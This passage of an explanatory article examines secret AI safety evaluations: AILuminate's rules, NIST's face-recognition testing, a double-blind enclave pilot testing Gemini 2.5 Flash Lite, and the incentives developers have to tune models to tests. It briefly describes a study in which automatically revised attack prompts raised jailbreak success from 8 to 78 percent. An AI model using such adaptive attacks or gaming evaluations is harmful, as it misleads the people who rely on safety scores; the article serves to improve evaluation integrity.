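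Under AILuminate's rules, developers mustn't tune a system to refuse whole topics just because the test covers them, and a system they advertise must match the one tested. Breaking these rules, even by accident, can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons checks compliance partly through technical measures and partly through developers' own declarations.

### Tests that never leave the tester

In the Face Recognition Vendor Test, companies submit their algorithms to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so NIST doesn't have to send out its test photographs. It keeps the photographs private, often even after the test has ended. Truong and colleagues use the test as a case study of secrecy that people trust. NIST has no product to sell, any company can enter, and the public reports rank the algorithms and analyse their errors, including differences between demographic groups.

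Companies can still tune their algorithms to the published scores, but they can't copy the photographs. NIST's arrangement also depends on companies being willing to hand over the algorithms they sell. Developers of leading AI models rarely hand over their models, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights (its internal numbers) could run it without the developer.

### The double-blind pilot

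In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a way to test a model without the developer or the evaluator revealing confidential information to the other. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software, and two evaluators used it to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched that January, used reserve prompts from AILuminate that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context.

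The method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the steps:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and any analysis code.
2. One party starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
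3. Each party asks for a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software, a short code that would change if the software did, and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they can first exchange dummy versions of the model or the prompts.
5. Each party uploads its real material in encrypted form, with any secret parts of its code blacked out.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
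7. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

Only AVERI could decrypt the replies to its prompts, and its staff graded them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential account of the results, and that nobody published a safety score. The pilot therefore shows that the procedure can work, but the public learned nothing from it about how safe the model is.

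Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at under 5 percent. Legal agreements and code review took more effort. The model also fitted on a single graphics chip, while the largest models would need many connected enclaves. Even so, this was a big advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That trial used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset), according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

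### What the enclave proves

An enclave can show that a particular piece of software is running and that the computer's owner can't read the data inside. This assurance depends on the chip's keys staying secret and on the chip maker and the cloud provider not colluding to break it.

The pilot ran on Google's cloud, even though Google was the company that wasn't supposed to see the prompts. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system and get an identical copy, because each build includes private signing keys. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have been too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code that handled its prompts.

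Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The joint technical report supports the weaker claim that Google would have had to defeat several safeguards, some of them its own, to see the prompts. This arrangement is still much better than sending Google the prompts in readable form. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, with an independent party checking the fingerprint, would remove part of the remaining doubt.

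An enclave also can't show what happened before it started. If a supplier had leaked a prompt, or the model had trained on a close copy, the fingerprint would look the same. The evidence that no model had seen AVERI's prompts comes from MLCommons' records and its contracts with suppliers. The enclave doesn't prevent adaptive reuse either. That would begin if Google changed the model in response to AVERI's account and AVERI ran the same prompts again.

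A test can also be secure without being good. AILuminate sends single prompts with no follow-up, and it doesn't represent skilled attackers who adjust to the replies. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval revised attack prompts automatically and raised their effectiveness from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. Running AILuminate in an enclave would not reveal a model's weakness to such attacks.

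### Private questions and a public design

Secrecy makes a test harder to game but also harder for outsiders to check. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content (including the questions, answers and scoring method) private and making its design (what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so) public.

Their template is the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Its publisher keeps questions secret while they are in use, but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI tests need stricter protection, because a student remembers only a few questions, while a company can record every prompt its model receives.

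Economic theory gives some support for hiding test content. In one model that Truong and colleagues discuss, an organisation says it will choose at random between two ways of weighting performance measures. Workers who don't know which it will use have to spread their effort across all the measures. Hidden prompts could similarly push developers towards general improvements. But openness works better in some other economic models, especially when people respond to a known test by improving instead of gaming it.

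The case for a public design rests more on trust. Scale AI runs private leaderboards and also sells training data to developers. Its customers' models might score well because the test resembles the data they bought, and outsiders can't easily check this without seeing the questions. Stanford publishes almost everything about its HELM benchmark, so anyone can check it or train a model on it.

The proposal is sensible, but Truong and colleagues support it with theory and five case studies and don't measure whether such tests give more accurate results. Outsiders also can't find a wrong answer key or a badly worded prompt by reading a public design. One remedy is to publish a sample. NIST suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks and holding out the rest, and AILuminate releases a tenth of its practice prompts. Publishing retired official prompts would be better, because outsiders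 could then check the questions that produced the grades.

### Reasons to cut corners

A farmer who skips the refuge harvests a better crop from that land, whereas a developer who tunes a system to a reserved test gets a better score for a system that may be no safer. This gives a company a reason to follow the rules for its internal tests, since breaking them mostly deprives the company itself of a warning. Shared tests are more like refuges, because each developer gains from a higher public grade, while everyone who relies on the test loses if it becomes unreliable.

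Developers have more reason to cheat on a test when other people act on the score. Google had little to gain from cheating in a pilot that published no result, so it's unclear how well the arrangement would work if a model's release depended on the result. The stakes may soon rise because, according to MINT Research, an Illinois law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance from 2028 and publish summaries.

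Cheating is also harder to detect in AI than in farming. An inspector can visit a field to see whether the refuge is there, but an auditor confirming that a test is unused has to rely largely on the developer's own records of its training data and past decisions.

In both fields, the organisations that check compliance often depend on those they check. Seed companies inspect the farmers who buy their seed. Companies that sponsored AILuminate could choose to have their systems included in its first results. AVERI took no payment for the pilot and refuses cash from leading AI companies, but it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested paying for audits from a shared industry fund, or letting companies pay for an auditor but not choose one. Seed companies could likewise pay for independent inspectors to check refuges.
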